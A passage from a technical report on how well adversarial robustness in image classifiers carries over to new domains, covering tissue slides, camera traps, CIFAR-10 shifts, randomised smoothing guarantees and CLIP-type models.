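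| OfficeHome | 72.0% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 34.0% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 79.7% | 58.8% | 69.2% | 47.1% |
| Tissue slides | 95.3% | 83.3% | 91.4% | 61.0% |
| Camera traps | 71.6% | 52.9% | 27.5% | 4.0% |

Without adversarial training, accuracy under attack in the new domain was below 0.4% on every dataset, so some of the resistance carries over, but the amount varies. Part of each fall in accuracy under attack comes from images that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. Dividing accuracy under attack by accuracy on unaltered images removes that part. On PACS, the adversarially trained classifier withstood the attack on 82% of the images it otherwise classified correctly in familiar styles, and on 75% in the new style. This share fell from 87% to 67% on tissue slides and from 74% to 14% on camera-trap images.

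On the tissue slides, ordinary accuracy was only four points lower at the new hospital than at the old ones, but accuracy under attack was 22 points lower. A hospital that relied on an ordinary external validation would have seen only the smaller drop and found little wrong.

TRADES gave higher accuracy under attack than the half-and-half method in both familiar and new domains on all five datasets. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found the same relation on a much larger scale in *OODRobustBench*, which tested 706 robust models under 23 data shifts and six kinds of attack that the models had not been trained against. Accuracy under attack fell sharply when the data shifted, but a model's accuracy under attack on familiar data almost perfectly predicted its accuracy under attack on shifted data. So although ordinary accuracy does not follow a linear trend with accuracy under attack, accuracy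 under attack before a shift does follow one with accuracy under attack after it.

RobustBench had already reported such a trend, but for 39 models of similar designs and three shifts. On the project's website, Li and colleagues argue that a linear trend among such similar models is unsurprising and an unreliable basis for prediction. Their own models vary much more in design and training. They conclude that making models more robust on familiar data will help under shift, but that exceeding the trend will require new methods.

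The trend is less useful for choosing between models with similar scores. Wang, Ding and Wang compared three ways of adversarially training the same network. One updates all the weights, and another, LoRA, freezes them and trains small added matrices. Their own method updates about 5% of the weights, choosing those with the largest gradients during a trial run of adversarial training. The table gives accuracy under a 20-step attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

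| Test images | All weights | LoRA | Selected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 43.6% | 41.6% | 44.4% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (newer photographs) | 25.1% | 27.1% | 28.2% |
| CINIC-10 (ImageNet photographs of the same classes) | 22.5% | 23.3% | 24.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.9% |

Updating all the weights made the network more resistant to attacks than LoRA did on CIFAR-10, but slightly less resistant on all three shifted test sets. One possible reason is that changing every weight lets the network overfit its defence to the training images. But updating all the weights also gave the highest accuracy of the three methods on unaltered images from each of these test sets, so a team would still have to decide how much it cares about attacks.

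Even the mild shift to CIFAR-10.1 had a large effect. When all the weights were updated, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.0% to 72.8%, a relative loss of 14%, while accuracy under attack fell from 43.6% to 25.1%, a relative loss of 43%.

### Guarantees in a new domain

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee instead of a test with particular attacks. The classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would receive that answer, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

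σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in Euclidean distance can alter the result. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, this certified radius is 0.58. In practice, developers estimate p from a large sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

The formula does not depend on where the image came from, so it holds equally well at a new hospital. But it guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same, even if the classifier has confidently mistaken a tumour for healthy tissue.

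Researchers count only correctly classified images when they measure certified robustness. Alhamoud and colleagues found that the average certified radius against pixel changes was about 6% smaller in a new PACS style than in the familiar ones. For tissue slides, the drop in certified accuracy at the new hospital was about four times what they had found on PACS. The visual difference between domains did not predict the loss. Photographs were the PACS style furthest from the others by a standard measure of image similarity, yet certified robustness carried over best to them.

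### From natural robustness to resistance against attack

Models such as CLIP are much more accurate than older classifiers under several natural shifts. Ford and colleagues' relation between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error suggests that they would need extreme accuracy to be harder to attack as well. If the boundary between classes is roughly flat, a model that is wrong on 0.1% of noisy copies of an image, at a noise level of 0.1, has an error about 0.31 away from the original. Moving the nearest error out to 0.5 would require an error rate in noise below 3 in 10 million. The two models would be indistinguishable on any ordinary test of accuracy under shift.

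Experiments on other models had similar results. Wang, Ding and Wang's ordinary ViT-B network had the highest accuracy on corrupted images of all the versions they tested (77.0% on CIFAR-10), but its accuracy fell to 0.00% when the same images were attacked. Alhamoud and colleagues' ordinary classifiers correctly classified 80.2% of images in a new PACS style, but only 0.3% after AutoAttack had altered them.

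*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found that pretraining on more data, or without labels, improved robustness to natural shifts, while adversarial training improved robustness to attacks. Within a single network design, improving one kind of robustness reduced the other.

Robustness to a natural shift may not extend to a stronger version of the same shift. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a model's advantage at one severity can disappear when the shift becomes slightly stronger, and that large pretrained models have this weakness too.

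None of these experiments attacked CLIP's zero-shot classifier, so they are only indirect evidence about it. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* included networks pretrained the same way as CLIP and adversarially fine-tuned them on six small datasets. It compared 80 combinations of pretrained network and training loss on unaltered images, corrupted images and three kinds of attack. When fine-tuning updated all the weights for 50 passes through the data, one of the CLIP-type networks had the second-highest total accuracy.

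When fine-tuning changed only the last layer, however, the three best combinations all used networks that had already been adversarially trained. This suggests that CLIP-type features are a good starting point for a defence but are not a defence by themselves. Developers who want both kinds of robustness still need adversarial training, and then need to check how it affects accuracy under the shifts they expect.
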